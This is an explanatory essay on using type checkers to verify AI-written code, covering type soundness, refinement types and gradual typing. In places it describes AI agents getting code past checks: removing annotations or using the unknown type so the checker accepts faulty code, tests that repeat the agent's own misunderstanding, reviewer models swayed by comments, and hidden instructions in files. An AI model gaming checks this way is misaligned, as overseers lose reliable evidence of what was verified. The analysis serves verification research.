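# Type checkers as verifiers of AI-written code, and the gaps left by gradual typing

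## Type checkers and the case for using them on AI-written code

A static type checker is a program that accepts or rejects source code by fixed typing rules, without running it. Programmers have used type checkers for decades, mostly to catch their own mistakes, such as passing text where a number belongs or leaving an argument out of a function call. Now that language models write a large share of new software, some engineers propose also using type checkers to check code that no person wrote and that perhaps no person will read closely. The appeal is that a type checker applies written rules, so its result does not depend on the judgement of another trained model. How much engineers can rely on that result depends on choices that language designers made long before anyone had this use in mind.

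### Types, annotations and the verdict

A type describes a set of values and the operations that make sense on them. In TypeScript, Microsoft's extension of JavaScript with types, `number` covers values such as 3 and 4.5, `string` covers pieces of text, and `number[]` covers lists in which every element is a number. An annotation is a type that the programmer writes into the source, usually after a colon, to state what a variable holds or what a function takes and returns. Here is a small function that adds up a list of prices:

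```typescript
function total(prices: number[]): number {
  let sum = 0;
  for (const p of prices) {
    sum = sum + p;
  }
  return sum;
}
```

The annotation `prices: number[]` restricts callers to lists of numbers. The second annotation, after the closing parenthesis, states that the function returns a number.

To check the function, the checker assigns a type to each expression and compares it with what the surrounding code requires. The variable `sum` starts as 0, so the checker gives it the type `number` without an annotation, which is called type inference. Each `p` comes from a `number[]`, so it is a `number`. Adding two numbers gives a `number`, so the assignment inside the loop passes. The last line also passes because it returns a `number`, as the annotation requires. The checker uses no actual prices, so its result holds for a list of any length, including an empty one.

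Now take two calls:

```typescript
total([3, 4, 5]);    // accepted
total(["3", "4"]);   // rejected
```

The quotation marks make the second list a list of text (`string[]`). No typing rule allows a `string[]` where the function requires a `number[]`, so the checker reports the mismatch and the line where it occurs.

Plain JavaScript, which has no static checker, runs the second call without an error. Its `+` operator adds numbers but joins text, and when one side is a number and the other is text, it converts the number to text and joins the two. So 0 and "3" give "03", and then "03" and "4" give "034". The function returns text that looks a little like a price, and the fault may surface much later, in an invoice or a database. An equivalent Python function stops with an error at the first addition, because Python checks the operands when it adds them. This is dynamic checking, which tests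 values while the program runs. It catches the mistake only if that line runs with that kind of value, whereas a static checker examines the call whether or not it ever runs.

By default, the TypeScript compiler produces runnable JavaScript even from code with type errors. Those errors therefore block nothing until a project configures its build, or its process for accepting changes, to stop on them.

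### Rules, trained reviewers and tests

A non-learned verifier is a check that applies written rules instead of a trained model. A static type checker is one example. The obvious alternative for AI-written code is to have a second AI system read and comment on it, which is already common practice. Much of this code is submitted by agents, which are AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps by editing files and running tools. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests (proposed changes that a project can accept or refuse) written by agents and by people in the same repositories. About 71% of the agent-written pull requests received a recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 57.63% of these, people and AI together 34.29%, and people alone 8.08%.

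Together, those figures mean that about 70% of the agent-written pull requests had no recorded human involvement in review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a separate study that put the share without a human review record at 61.4%. The share was about the same for human-written pull requests in the first comparison, at 69.2%, so the problem is not peculiar to AI code. The developer who gave the agent its task may also have read the result before submitting it, without leaving a record. Still, when a project relies on review to catch an agent's mistakes, the reviewer is often another model.

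A model reviewing code can catch problems that no typing rule covers, such as `total` ignoring a discount the shop has advertised. But its verdict depends on its training, the wording of the request and often chance, so the same model may pass a change on one run and flag it on the next. Comments in the code can also influence the verdict, including one claiming that someone has already checked the prices. A type checker covers a much narrower range of problems, but ordinary comments don't affect its result.

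A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For example, a test might check that `total([3, 4, 5])` returns 12. Once written, a test is a non-learned verifier, like a type checker, and it can catch faults that the type checker accepts. If `total` started from 1 instead of 0, every type would still match, but the test would fail because the result would be 13. However, the test covers only one list, and somebody had to choose that list and work out the right answer.

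When an agent writes code, it often writes the tests too. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes current agents as working in a loop, invoking build systems and test frameworks until they consider the task complete. An agent that has misunderstood how a shop computes a total can write the same mistake into both the function and its test, and the test will pass. But the language's designers wrote the typing rules, and an agent working on the shop's code normally has no reason to change them, although it does write the annotations they apply to.

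A verifier's trusted base is everything that must work correctly for its verdict to hold. For the price-list function, this includes the typing rules, the checker that implements them, the project's settings for the checker, and the software that turns TypeScript into JavaScript and runs it. The checker is itself a large program with bugs of its own. If the prices come from somebody else's library, the trusted base may also include a declaration file, which is a separate file that lists the types of the library's functions. Duncan (2026) points out in *The New Blub Paradox*, an essay on the choice of programming languages for AI-assisted work, that people often write these files by hand and that nothing checks them against the library's code. If a declaration file gives the type of a price as `number` when the library returns text, the checker will accept the call to `total`, and the result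 will be the "034" of the earlier example.

### How much code agents write, and in which languages

The amount of agent-written code grew quickly during 2026. GitHub, the largest platform for hosting source code, released its annual activity report, *Octoverse* (2026), on 28 October. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 40% of the pull requests opened on the platform in September began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. There were 110 million of these agent-started pull requests in September, about six times the March figure and roughly 3.7 million a day. Of these, 87% changed more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests, which gives reviewers more to keep in mind.

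GitHub counted pull requests, not lines of code, so agents did not necessarily write 40% of the new code. The count includes only agents whose involvement GitHub could detect, so their actual share of pull requests is at least 40%. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that the figures measure activity, not software quality. GitHub linked the acceleration, which began around June, to better models, wider agent tooling and more use of cloud execution, without attributing it to any one of them.

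TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript in August 2025 to become GitHub's most used language, with an estimated 2.6 million developers, 66% more than a year earlier. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) attributes part of that growth to web frameworks that set up new projects in TypeScript by default, and describes the evidence for AI's contribution as correlational. TypeScript kept first place in 2026, according to *Nuxt DevTools V4, It's JS Engine Season, and TypeScript Still #1* (2026) from the TypeScript developer podcast TypeScript.fm. Surveys of programmers give a somewhat different order. Among the more than 30,000 respondents to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 62% used JavaScript and 58% used Python. Of the respondents who used AI coding assistants or agents, 73% did so daily.

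None of these language figures counts agent-written code separately. But agents mostly work in projects that people have already started, in the languages those people chose, so TypeScript, JavaScript and Python probably account for much of what agents write. The type checkers that matter most in practice are therefore those for TypeScript and Python.

### The proposal and its difficulty

A type checker usually takes seconds on a small project and needs only computing time, so an agent can run it after every edit. The result is also repeatable, so anyone who doubts an acceptance can run the same version of the checker on the same code with the same settings and get the same answer. The result doesn't depend on how confident the agent sounds or how plausible its code looks, either of which can sway a tired human reviewer or a model that has learned to find fluent code convincing.

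Duncan also argues that agents can multiply the amount of code a team produces without multiplying the people who must make the pieces fit together. Fred Brooks similarly argued fifty years ago that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, because each new person adds coordination work. Duncan thinks agents make this problem worse, since people must check each burst of generated code against everything it touches. A compiler with a strong type system does part of that checking. If one agent changes `total` to require a list of price objects and another agent's code still passes a list of numbers, the type checker finds the conflict on the next build, even if nobody remembers that the two pieces are related.

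The error message also helps the agent repair the code, because it identifies the line and the two types that disagree. The agent can then run the check again. Duncan reports building a library for HTML documents with heavy help from a model in Haskell, which has a much stricter type system than TypeScript, and credits the compiler with immediately rejecting the model's mistakes. This is one programmer's account of one project, with no comparison project in another language, so it shows that repeated checking and repair can work, but not how much the types contributed to the success.

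GitHub has made a similar case to a wider audience. In its *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development*, Idan Gazit of GitHub Next, the company's research group, explained the appeal of typed languages: "I want a fast way to know whether that code is correct." A type checker is fast, but code can pass it and still be wrong, as the version of `total` that starts from 1 does. In an earlier article on typed languages, GitHub also cited an academic finding that 94% of the compilation errors in model-written code were type errors, and invited readers to imagine that share of their failures disappearing. That figure covers only errors that a compiler had already caught, so it doesn't measure how many faults compile cleanly and reach users.

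A more basic difficulty is that Duncan's argument assumes a sound type system, one in which an accepted program cannot commit a stated class of errors when it runs. TypeScript's type system is not sound, and its designers did not aim for soundness. They accepted some type errors at run time to make the language easy to use with existing JavaScript. Python makes annotations optional. Both languages allow checked and unchecked code in the same program, which is known as gradual typing, and both provide ways to exempt a value from checking. Replacing `number[]` with `any` in the price-list function makes the checker accept `total(["3", "4"])`, which it rejected before, and the program returns "034", as plain JavaScript does.

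Duncan concludes that teams should stop treating TypeScript as the default and choose a stricter language where they can. That advice does little for existing code or for browser programs, where Duncan concedes that TypeScript is hard to avoid. In those projects, the agent whose code is being checked can also decide, with each annotation, how much of that code the checker examines.

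## What type soundness guarantees about accepted code

Type soundness is the guarantee that an accepted program cannot commit a stated class of errors when it runs. It is a theorem about a particular language and its typing rules. A program is well-typed if those rules can assign types consistently to all its parts. In *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, Milner (1978) proved that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong", which became the field's slogan.

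Milner worked with a very small language, with functions, conditionals and little else, and gave every expression in it a mathematical meaning. Only two mistakes could give an expression the special value *wrong*: using something other than true or false as the condition of an `if`, and calling something that is not a function. Milner proved that the value of a well-typed expression always belongs to the expression's type. Since *wrong* belongs to no type, a well-typed expression cannot produce it.

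Milner's "going wrong" was a technical term from the start. It covered two failures, and computing a wrong answer was not one of them. Even so, Milner reported that the checker had trapped a significant proportion of programmers' errors in nearly two years of use in ML, his group's language.

### Progress and preservation

Milner's method was hard to extend to larger languages, such as those whose programs change stored data or run several tasks at once. Wright and Felleisen (1994), in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*, treated running a program as rewriting it one step at a time, like simplifying an arithmetic expression. Their proof extended to mutable data and exceptions with little change. Timany, Krebbers and colleagues (2024), in *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness*, credit Robert Harper with reorganising the proof into the two theorems that textbooks now teach.

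In the usual notation, e : τ means the expression e has type τ, and e ↦ e′ means one step of evaluation turns e into e′. A value is a finished result, such as the number 7.

- **Preservation:** if e : τ and e ↦ e′, then e′ : τ.
- **Progress:** if e : τ, then either e is a value or there is some e′ such that e ↦ e′.

An expression is stuck if it is not a value and has no next step. Progress means that a well-typed expression is not stuck, and preservation means that it stays well-typed as it runs.

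Take (1 + 2) + 4, in a language whose typing rule for addition requires two numbers and gives a number. The checker finds that 1 + 2 is a number, and so the whole expression is too. Evaluation then takes two steps:

(1 + 2) + 4 ↦ 3 + 4 ↦ 7

The first expression is well-typed and is not a value, so by progress it has a next step, which replaces 1 + 2 with 3. By preservation the result, 3 + 4, is still a number. It isn't a value either, so by progress it has another step, which gives 7. By preservation 7 is a number, and evaluation ends there because 7 is a value. The checker examined only the first expression, but the two theorems extend its result to every later one.

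Replacing the 2 with text gives (1 + "2") + 4. If the language has no evaluation rule for adding a number to text, this expression is stuck immediately, and the typing rule for addition rejects it in advance. JavaScript has such a rule, so the expression evaluates to "124". What counts as *going wrong* therefore depends on how the language defines evaluation, as *Focusing on Refinement Typing* (2022) notes about Milner's slogan. A soundness theorem for a typed version of JavaScript could not treat every mixed addition as a failure. It would need a different guarantee, for instance that an expression of type `number` never produces text.

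A program in a sound language can still crash, for example when it divides by zero. In 3 / 0 both operands are numbers, so an ordinary typing rule accepts it, but arithmetic gives no result and the expression is stuck. *Type Safety*, a chapter of Harper's textbook *Practical Foundations for Programming Languages*, describes two repairs. Language designers can strengthen the type system until no accepted program divides by zero, or they can add a run-time test that stops the program with a defined error. Most choose the test, because a checker that demanded proof of a non-zero divisor would reject too many reasonable programs. To allow for the error, the progress theorem then needs a third case, so that a well-typed expression is a value, has a next step, or has reported an error.

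### Soundness and completeness

*Unit 6 Summary* (Grossman, 2018), a set of course notes from the University of Washington, defines soundness and completeness relative to some error X that a checker is supposed to prevent. The checker is sound if it never accepts a program that produces X on some input. It is complete if it never rejects a program that avoids X on every input. Either property is easy to get alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

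For almost any error worth preventing, no checker can be sound and complete and also finish on every program. Suppose one existed for adding a number to text, in a language where that is an error. Take any program P that handles only numbers, and so can't cause this error, and build a new program that runs P and then evaluates 1 + "2". The new program causes the error exactly when P finishes, so the checker's result would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

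Designers usually give up completeness, because programmers don't want a compiler that may run forever. The price is that the checker rejects some harmless code. Here is an example that uses the `total` function from the previous section, which requires a list of numbers:

```typescript
total(1 + 1 === 2 ? [3, 4] : ["3", "4"]);   // rejected
```

The expression in the brackets picks the first list if 1 + 1 equals 2 and the second otherwise, so it always picks the first. But the checker doesn't evaluate the condition, so it requires both lists to fit the expected type, and the second does not.

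Type checkers also reject code that people want. Milner gives the example of a function that takes another function and applies it to each of two arguments. A programmer might want to pass it a list-reversing function, a list of numbers and a list of words. Reversing each list would work, but Milner's rules require the two lists to have the same type, so the checker rejects the call. The programmer has to write out the two reversals instead.

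If a sound checker accepts a program, the errors its type system rules out will not happen on any input, provided the rest of the trusted base works. If it rejects a program, it has only failed to establish that the program is safe. *A Complementary Approach to Incorrectness Typing* (Li, Pull and Ramsay, 2025) notes that a rejected program may contain an error or may lie beyond what the type system can reason about. An agent that edits code until the errors stop may therefore change code that was fine.

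Li and colleagues designed a type system that can also prove that a program fails. It can state what must have been true for an expression to produce a result. For example, suppose a function `power` raises x to the power y by repeated multiplication. The system can prove that if `power x y` gives an integer, then y was an integer. The same claim about x would be false, because the function returns 1 whenever y is 0, without using x. The system can also prove that `power` never produces a value when the base is 0 and the exponent is a function, so it either fails or runs forever. Li and colleagues used the system to show that several textbook programs in the style of Erlang, a language for telephone and messaging systems, go wrong. When everyday checkers for TypeScript and Python reject a program, they don't prove that it would fail.

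### How much a type can specify

Acceptance also depends on how much the type requires. Suppose someone asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and receives this:

```typescript
function sort(xs: number[]): number[] {
  return [];
}
```

A type checker accepts a function that returns an empty list where a list of numbers is expected, even if that is the wrong result, because an empty list is a list of numbers. *Refinement Types* (Jhala and Vazou, 2020) illustrates the same limit with sorting. An ordinary type can ensure that a sorting function returns a list, but not that the list contains the input's elements in order.

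Some ordinary types are surprisingly restrictive. A function of type `for all a, a → a` takes a value of any type the caller chooses and returns a value of that same type. If the caller chooses a type whose only member is the number 5 and passes in 5, the function must return 5 if it returns at all. The same reasoning works for any other value, so the function can only return its input. A function of type `number → number`, by contrast, could return any number. The qualification "if it returns at all" is needed because a computation that never finishes produces no value that could violate its type, and Milner's system accordingly gives such a computation every type. The argument also fails if the language lets a function return any value under an unchecked cast, an instruction to treat a value as having a type without verifying it.

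A refinement type adds a logical condition to an ordinary type. Jhala and Vazou write the non-negative integers as int{v : 0 ≤ v}, meaning the integers v for which 0 ≤ v holds. Division can then require a divisor of type int{v : v ≠ 0}. Suppose the shop wants the average price, and a function divides the total by the number of prices, n. The checker knows that the length of a list is never negative, so it has to establish the following:

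for every n, if n ≥ 0 then n ≠ 0

This is false when n is 0, so the checker rejects the function, and the programmer learns about the empty list before any customer does. If the function first tests that n > 0 and divides only in that case, the checker can use the result of the test:

for every n, if n ≥ 0 and n > 0 then n ≠ 0

This is true, and the checker accepts the function. TypeScript's own checker accepts the function even without the test. The function then returns NaN ("not a number") for an empty list, which TypeScript classes as a `number`.

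A refinement checker passes these conditions to an SMT solver, a program that decides certain kinds of logical formulas. Jhala and Vazou restrict the conditions to a logic in which the solver can always reach an answer, so acceptance doesn't depend on a particular solver's heuristics. Deciding the conditions can still be NP-hard or worse, meaning no known method is fast on every case, but *Explicit Refinement Types* (2023) notes that solvers usually work well in practice.

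Dependent types go further by letting a result's type depend on an argument's value. A sorting function's type can require it to return, for every input list xs, a list ys and a proof that ys is in order and is a permutation of xs (the same elements, each the same number of times). The function that always returns an empty list now fails, because nobody can prove that an empty list is a permutation of [3, 1]. Whoever writes the code, whether a person or a model, usually has to supply much of the proof. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, works this way.

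How much each requirement rules out can be seen by asking what incorrect function would still pass:

| What the type requires of the result | An incorrect sort that the checker still accepts |
|---|---|
| A list of numbers | Always returns the empty list |
| A list as long as the input | Returns the input unchanged |
| A list in ascending order | Always returns the empty list |
| An ascending permutation of the input | None, if the function returns |

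A type that only requires a sorting function's output to be in order still accepts a useless function that always returns an empty list, as the plainest type does. Somebody has to notice this gap and write the stronger requirement. The right requirement is well known for sorting, but nobody has written one down for most business software.

### Well-typed programs that do the wrong thing

Grossman gives two faulty versions of a function that raises x to the power y. In the first, the recursive call passes its two arguments as a pair, although the function expects them one at a time. ML's type checker rejects this version. In Racket, a related language without static types, the fault shows up only when someone runs the function with a y other than 0. The second version adds where it should multiply. ML accepts it because every type still matches, as in the version of `total` that starts from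 1. For 2 to the power 3, it computes 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 and returns 7 instead of 8.

Ordinary types also do not ensure that a program finishes. Progress guarantees that an unfinished program can take another step, and a program in an endless loop always can. TypeScript accepts a function declared to return a `number` whose body is only `while (true) {}`.

A payment function is a harder test, because the result of a mistake is real harm and not just a wrong number on a screen. This one should pay a supplier's invoice out of the shop's account:

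```typescript
type Account = { id: string; balance: number };
type Invoice = { supplierId: string; amount: number };

function settle(invoice: Invoice, shop: Account,
                supplier: Account, courier: Account): void {
  shop.balance = shop.balance - invoice.amount;
  courier.balance = courier.balance + invoice.amount;
}
```

The code pays the courier, and the checker accepts it because `courier.balance` and `invoice.amount` are both numbers, their sum is a number, and `courier.balance` can hold a number. If the last line named `supplier` instead, the checker would accept it for the same reasons. Making the type system sound wouldn't help, because neither version gets stuck.

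Stronger types could catch the mistake. If supplier and courier accounts had distinct types, the function could be restricted to paying suppliers, though it might still pay the wrong one. A refinement could rule that out too by requiring the credited account's `id` to equal `invoice.supplierId`. But if a fraudster had replaced the supplier's id on the invoice with their own, the program would meet the requirement and still send the money to the fraudster.

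The annotation `void` means that callers should expect no useful result from `settle`, but it doesn't limit what else the function does. The checker would accept a body that also sent the shop's customer list to a stranger, as long as each call received arguments of the right types. *Focusing on Refinement Typing* includes information leaks among the failures that conventional types cannot express. An agent could write the same well-typed code whether it misunderstood the task or followed malicious instructions hidden in a file.

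### Syntactic and semantic soundness

Timany and colleagues argue that progress and preservation are weaker than many researchers assume, even as a guarantee about types. The two theorems are together called syntactic soundness because they apply only to programs whose whole text satisfies the typing rules. If any part of a program uses an unsafe feature, such as an unchecked cast, the theorems don't cover the program, even if the programmer was careful.

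They also don't ensure that one part of a program can keep its data private. Timany and colleagues demonstrate this with a module that hands out numbers from a private counter, starting at 0, and can check that a number is genuine by testing whether it is below the counter. They then add to the language an operation called `gremlin`, which may reset any integer in memory to 0. Replacing one integer with another leaves every type correct, so progress and preservation still hold. But after the module has handed out 0 and raised its counter to 1, `gremlin` can set the counter back to 0, and the check then fails on a genuine number. Real languages have had similar features. Before version 9, Java gave programmers no way to stop other code from altering an object's private data through reflection, a facility for inspecting and changing a running program.

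Semantic soundness instead defines a type by behaviour. Code belongs to a type if it behaves safely whenever other code uses it at that type, however it is written internally. A researcher can then prove that a module with an unsafe operation is safe to use, and combine it with code that the ordinary checker has accepted. Milner's original theorem was of this kind. The method has since supported a machine-checked soundness proof for a significant part of Rust, a language whose libraries often contain unsafe code. However, no algorithm can decide in general whether code behaves safely, so people have to construct these proofs case by case, and everyday checkers still rely on syntactic rules.

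The difference matters for occurrence typing, a feature TypeScript programmers use constantly, in which a run-time test narrows the type of a variable. If x might be a number or text, the checker treats it as a number inside the branch that runs only when `typeof x === "number"`. *Revisiting Soundness for Occurrence Typing, Semantically* (Fu, Angiuli and Tobin-Hochstadt, 2026) shows that this feature undermines the standard proof in Typed Racket, a typed version of Racket. In one example, which the checker accepts, an expression takes the logarithm of z if z is a number and the length of z if z is text. When the program runs with z equal to 7, evaluation replaces every z with 7, so the branch for text now takes the length of the number 7. That branch is ill-typed, even though it will never run. A harmless step has therefore turned a well-typed expression into an ill-typed one, and preservation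 fails.

A 2010 paper on Typed Racket, which Tobin-Hochstadt co-wrote, tried to avoid this problem with a different style of proof. Fu and colleagues found that the proof was flawed, partly because its types referred to variables that had gone out of scope. Several later papers copied the approach and its flaws.

The investigation also found a soundness bug in Typed Racket's checker. In the team's example, a function takes any value x and then a test f, whose type allows it to return true only if x is a number. If f returns true, the function adds 1 to x. When x is an empty piece of text, the checker should reject any f that can return true, since text is never a number. Instead, it dropped the condition from f's type and accepted an f that always returns true. The program then tried to add 1 to text and stopped with the kind of error that the type system was supposed to exclude. Fu and colleagues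 corrected the rules and proved semantic soundness for the corrected version in Lean. Their proof covers a small core language, not the full Typed Racket implementation that programmers run.

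## Gradual typing and why removing annotations satisfies the checker

Progress and preservation apply to programs in which the checker can work out a type for every part. A large JavaScript or Python project may have no annotations, and few teams want to annotate everything at once. *Gradual Typing for Functional Languages* (Siek and Taha, 2006) proposed a type system that lets programmers add types a few at a time, and named the approach gradual typing. Some languages, such as Visual Basic.NET, already mixed static and dynamic checking in much this way. The paper supplied a theory, including exact rules for what a checker does when it doesn't know a type.

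Their language, the gradually typed lambda calculus, has little besides constants, functions and function calls. λx:Int. x + 1 is a function that takes an integer x and returns x + 1. Writing a function before an argument calls it, so (λx:Int. x + 1) 5 gives 6. The calculus has the usual types plus the unknown type, written ?, which turns off static checking for a value. A parameter without an annotation has type ?, so deleting an annotation has the same effect as replacing it with ?.

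### Consistency

In a simple static language, the checker accepts a call if the argument's type equals the parameter's type. Siek and Taha replaced equality with a looser relation called consistency, written ~, which compares only the known parts of two types. Writing S → T for the type of functions from S to T, the rules are:

- ? ~ T and T ~ ?, for every type T.
- B ~ B, for every base type B, such as Int or Bool.
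- S₁ → S₂ ~ T₁ → T₂, if S₁ ~ T₁ and S₂ ~ T₂.

By the last rule, ? → Int is consistent with Int → Int, so a programmer can pass an unannotated function to a library routine that expects a function from integers to integers. Bool → Int is not consistent with Int → Int, because both parameter types are known and they differ.

*Gradual Refinement Types*, by Lehmann and Tanter, explains relations between gradual types in terms of plausibility. A gradual type stands for all the static types it could turn out to be, and two gradual types are consistent if some choice of static types would make them equal. Int → ? and ? → Bool are consistent because both could turn out to be Int → Bool.

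Consistency is not transitive. Int ~ ? and ? ~ Bool both hold, but Int ~ Bool does not. The ? could stand for Int in the first comparison and Bool in the second, and the two don't have to match. If consistency were transitive, every type would be consistent with every other through ?, and the checker would never find a mismatch.

Siek and Taha ran into this problem in their first attempt, which they based on Thatte's earlier system, quasi-static typing. Thatte treated the unknown type as a supertype of all other types and used subtyping, which is transitive, to convert values up to it and back down. The resulting rules accepted a program that passed the boolean `true` to a function annotated to take a number. Thatte had added a second pass to catch conversions that could never succeed, but it also accepted this program.

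### Function calls and casts

The most important rule in the calculus covers function calls. Suppose e₁ is the expression in function position, with type F, and e₂ is the argument, with type A. The checker accepts the call e₁ e₂ and gives it the type R under two conditions:

fun(F) = P → R  and  A ~ P

Here P is the parameter type and R is the result type. The operation fun extracts them from a function type, so fun(Int → Bool) is Int → Bool. It treats an unknown type as a function whose parameter and result types are unknown, so fun(?) is ? → ?. fun(Int) is undefined, so the checker rejects any call to a value of type Int.

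Each time the rule relies on a ?, the checker has accepted something it couldn't verify. The compiler records the debt by inserting a cast, written e : S ⇒ T, which converts the value of e from type S to type T. Unlike the unchecked casts of the previous section, these casts carry out a run-time check. The compiler turns the call above into:

(e₁ : F ⇒ P → R) (e₂ : A ⇒ P)

A cast from Int to Int does nothing. A cast from Int to ? always succeeds and leaves the value tagged with its type. A cast from ? to Int checks the tag. If the tag is Int, the program continues with the plain integer. Otherwise, it stops with a cast error that identifies the source location that produced the cast.

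### One annotation changed

Take a function that adds 1 to a truth value, applied to true:

(λx:Bool. x + 1) true

The checker rejects it, because addition needs an Int on each side, x is a Bool, and Bool is not consistent with Int. Changing the annotation to Int fixes the function body and breaks the call, since the argument true is still a Bool. Now change it to ?:

(λx:?. x + 1) true

Inside the function, ? ~ Int holds, so the addition passes. At the call, Bool ~ ? holds, so the argument passes. The checker makes these two comparisons separately and never compares Bool with Int, so it accepts the program and gives it the type Int. Only ? works as the annotation for x, because the type of x has to be consistent with both Bool and Int.

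With its casts inserted, the program runs like this:

```
(λx:?. (x : ? ⇒ Int) + 1) (true : Bool ⇒ ?)
  ↦  (true : Bool ⇒ ? ⇒ Int) + 1
  ↦  cast error
```

The first step substitutes the tagged value for x. The cast to Int then fails because the tag is Bool, which stops the program before the addition. Both versions contain the same error, adding 1 to true, but after the edit it is caught at run time instead of by the checker. Siek and Taha trace almost the same pair, using a successor function instead of addition.

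*Refined Criteria for Gradual Typing* (Siek, Vitousek and colleagues, 2015) gives a more realistic example, a Python function for the greatest common divisor that should always return three numbers but has two return statements, one of which gives only two. The checker reports that a pair conflicts with the declared return type when the function is fully annotated, but reports nothing when the annotations are removed. A test with 0 as the first argument would also miss the fault, because that input leads to the correct return statement.

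### Precision and the gradual guarantee

A type becomes less precise when ? replaces some part of it. Writing S ⊑ T for "S is at least as precise as T" (some papers point the symbol the other way), the rules resemble those for consistency:

- T ⊑ ?, for every type T.
- B ⊑ B, for every base type B.
- S₁ → S₂ ⊑ T₁ → T₂, if S₁ ⊑ T₁ and S₂ ⊑ T₂.

So Int → Int ⊑ Int → ? ⊑ ? → ? ⊑ ?, while neither Int nor Bool is more precise than the other. Unlike consistency, precision is transitive and not symmetric. It also applies to programs, where e ⊑ e′ if the two are identical except that the annotations in e are at least as precise as those in e′.

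By 2015 people were using "gradual typing" for almost any mixture of static and dynamic checking. Siek and colleagues proposed a stricter test, the gradual guarantee, which relates programs that differ only in their annotations. Under this guarantee, if the checker accepts a program, it also accepts the same program with some or all of its annotations removed, though possibly at a less precise type.

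- **Static half:** the checker also accepts e′, at some type T′ with T ⊑ T′.
- **Dynamic half:** if e produces a value v, then e′ produces a value v′ with v ⊑ v′, and if e runs forever, so does e′. Conversely, if e′ produces a value or runs forever, then e either does likewise or stops with a cast error.

Siek and colleagues illustrate this with the program (λy. y) ((λx. x) 42), which passes 42 through two functions that each return their argument unchanged. Different annotations on y and x give different outcomes:

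| Type of y | Type of x | Checker | Result of running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ? | ? | Accepts | 42 |
| Int | ? | Accepts | 42 |
| Int | Int | Accepts | 42 |
| Bool | ? | Accepts | Cast error |
| Bool | Bool | Rejects | |

Adding a wrong annotation can make the type checker reject a program or cause a cast error at runtime, but removing an annotation from an accepted program can do neither. *Gradual Typing for Effect Handlers* (2023) says informally that making annotations less precise "can only make it easier to satisfy the static type checker".

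The static half holds because two consistent types remain consistent when known parts of either are replaced with ?, so every comparison that passed before still passes. The dynamic half is much harder to prove, because a function may have picked up a series of casts by the time the program calls it. Siek and colleagues checked the main part of their proof with the proof assistant Isabelle. In *Gradual Guarantee via Step-Indexed Logical Relations in Agda*, Siek (2024) proved the result again in another proof assistant, Agda, using a method that researchers had meanwhile applied to more elaborate languages.

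### From a rejection to an acceptance

The gradual guarantee doesn't by itself show that an author can get a rejected program accepted, since it starts from a program the checker already accepts. That conclusion needs a separate theorem about programs with no types. The full argument has three premises:

1. Every untyped program has a counterpart in the gradual language that the checker accepts.
2. The counterpart behaves as the untyped program does, errors included.
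3. The author is free to choose the annotations.

Whenever the checker rejects a program, the author can delete the type annotations, write the gradually typed counterpart of the resulting untyped program, and submit that instead. The checker accepts it, but any operation that would have failed in the untyped program still fails at run time.

The first premise follows almost directly from the rule for calls. If every parameter has type ?, every argument is consistent with its parameter. The expression being called is then either a function whose parameter has type ?, or a value of type ?, which the rule treats as a function from ? to ?. Only constants could still cause an inconsistency. In *Robust Dynamic Embedding for Gradual Typing*, Jacobs, Toro and colleagues (2025) prove both premises for a somewhat larger language, for programs in which every variable has a definition. An agent that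 misspells a variable's name therefore can't use ? to make the checker accept the program.

Constants need more care because they have types without anybody annotating them. The expression true + 1 contains no parameter, so there is no annotation to delete, and the checker rejects it. Siek and Taha noticed that such an expression counts as both completely unannotated and completely annotated, so a checker has to choose which way to treat it, and they chose rejection. The remedy is an ascription, written e :: T, which states a type for an expression. Tanter (2025), in *Gradual Typing*, a set of tutorial slides, takes the absurd program 7 3, which calls the number 7 as if it were a function. The checker rejects it, but accepts this version:

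(7 :: ?) (3 :: ?)

The program then fails when it runs. Even in a language without ascriptions, a programmer can avoid the type error by passing a value through the function λx. x, whose parameter has type ?. The function returns the same value with type ?, so ((λx. x) true) + 1 passes the checker, although true + 1 does not. Siek and Taha used this technique in their translation of untyped programs.

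Deleting annotations is also not enough to satisfy the checker in a language with type inference. Castagna, Lanvin and colleagues (2019), in *Gradual Typing*, consider a function that returns both x + 1 and the logical negation of x, which no static type for x allows. Their system infers only static types for parameters without annotations, so it rejects the function until the programmer writes ? on the parameter. A language designer can thus force the programmer to leave a mark that a reviewer could search for, although the checker still accepts the marked version. Practical checkers may be more lenient. According to Astral's *Typing FAQ*, part of the documentation for the Python checker ty, ty assigns a type named Unknown when it can't fully infer a type. Unknown behaves like Python's Any, but the programmer never has to write it.

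An agent that can't change the annotations on the other side of a boundary can still get a call with the wrong type of argument past the checker. Siek and colleagues describe an untyped function that calls a fully annotated one for greatest common divisors, which requires integers. The untyped function might receive a piece of text and pass it on. The checker accepts the call because the type ? is consistent with Int, however strictly the other programmer annotated the receiving function. In the calculus, a cast stops the text just before it enters the annotated function, but the static checker offers no such protection.

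The same freedom lets a programmer give a precise type to code that the checker never checked against that type. Since the unknown type ? is consistent with every type, a programmer can use it throughout a function and then ascribe the type Int → Int to the whole function. The checker then treats the function as an ordinary typed one wherever it is used. A function's outer annotation is therefore weak evidence of how thoroughly its body was checked.

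A programmer can have a legitimate reason to write ?. Jacobs and colleagues give a short function that takes another function of three truth values and tests whether it returns true for every combination. The code works correctly, but an ordinary static checker rejects it because the number of arguments still to supply depends on a counter that changes as the program runs. With ? on one parameter, a gradual checker accepts it. The unknown type is meant to admit sound code like this that a cautious checker would reject. But the same rules also accept Tanter's example, which calls the number 7 as if it were a function, so somebody has to read or run the code to tell the two apart.

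### What soundness still promises

The gradually typed lambda calculus is sound in a sense that allows for cast errors. If the checker accepts a program at type T, the program either produces a value of type T, runs forever, or stops with a reported cast error. For example, (λx:?. x + 1) true has type Int, so it cannot return a string or a boolean, but it can stop with a cast error.

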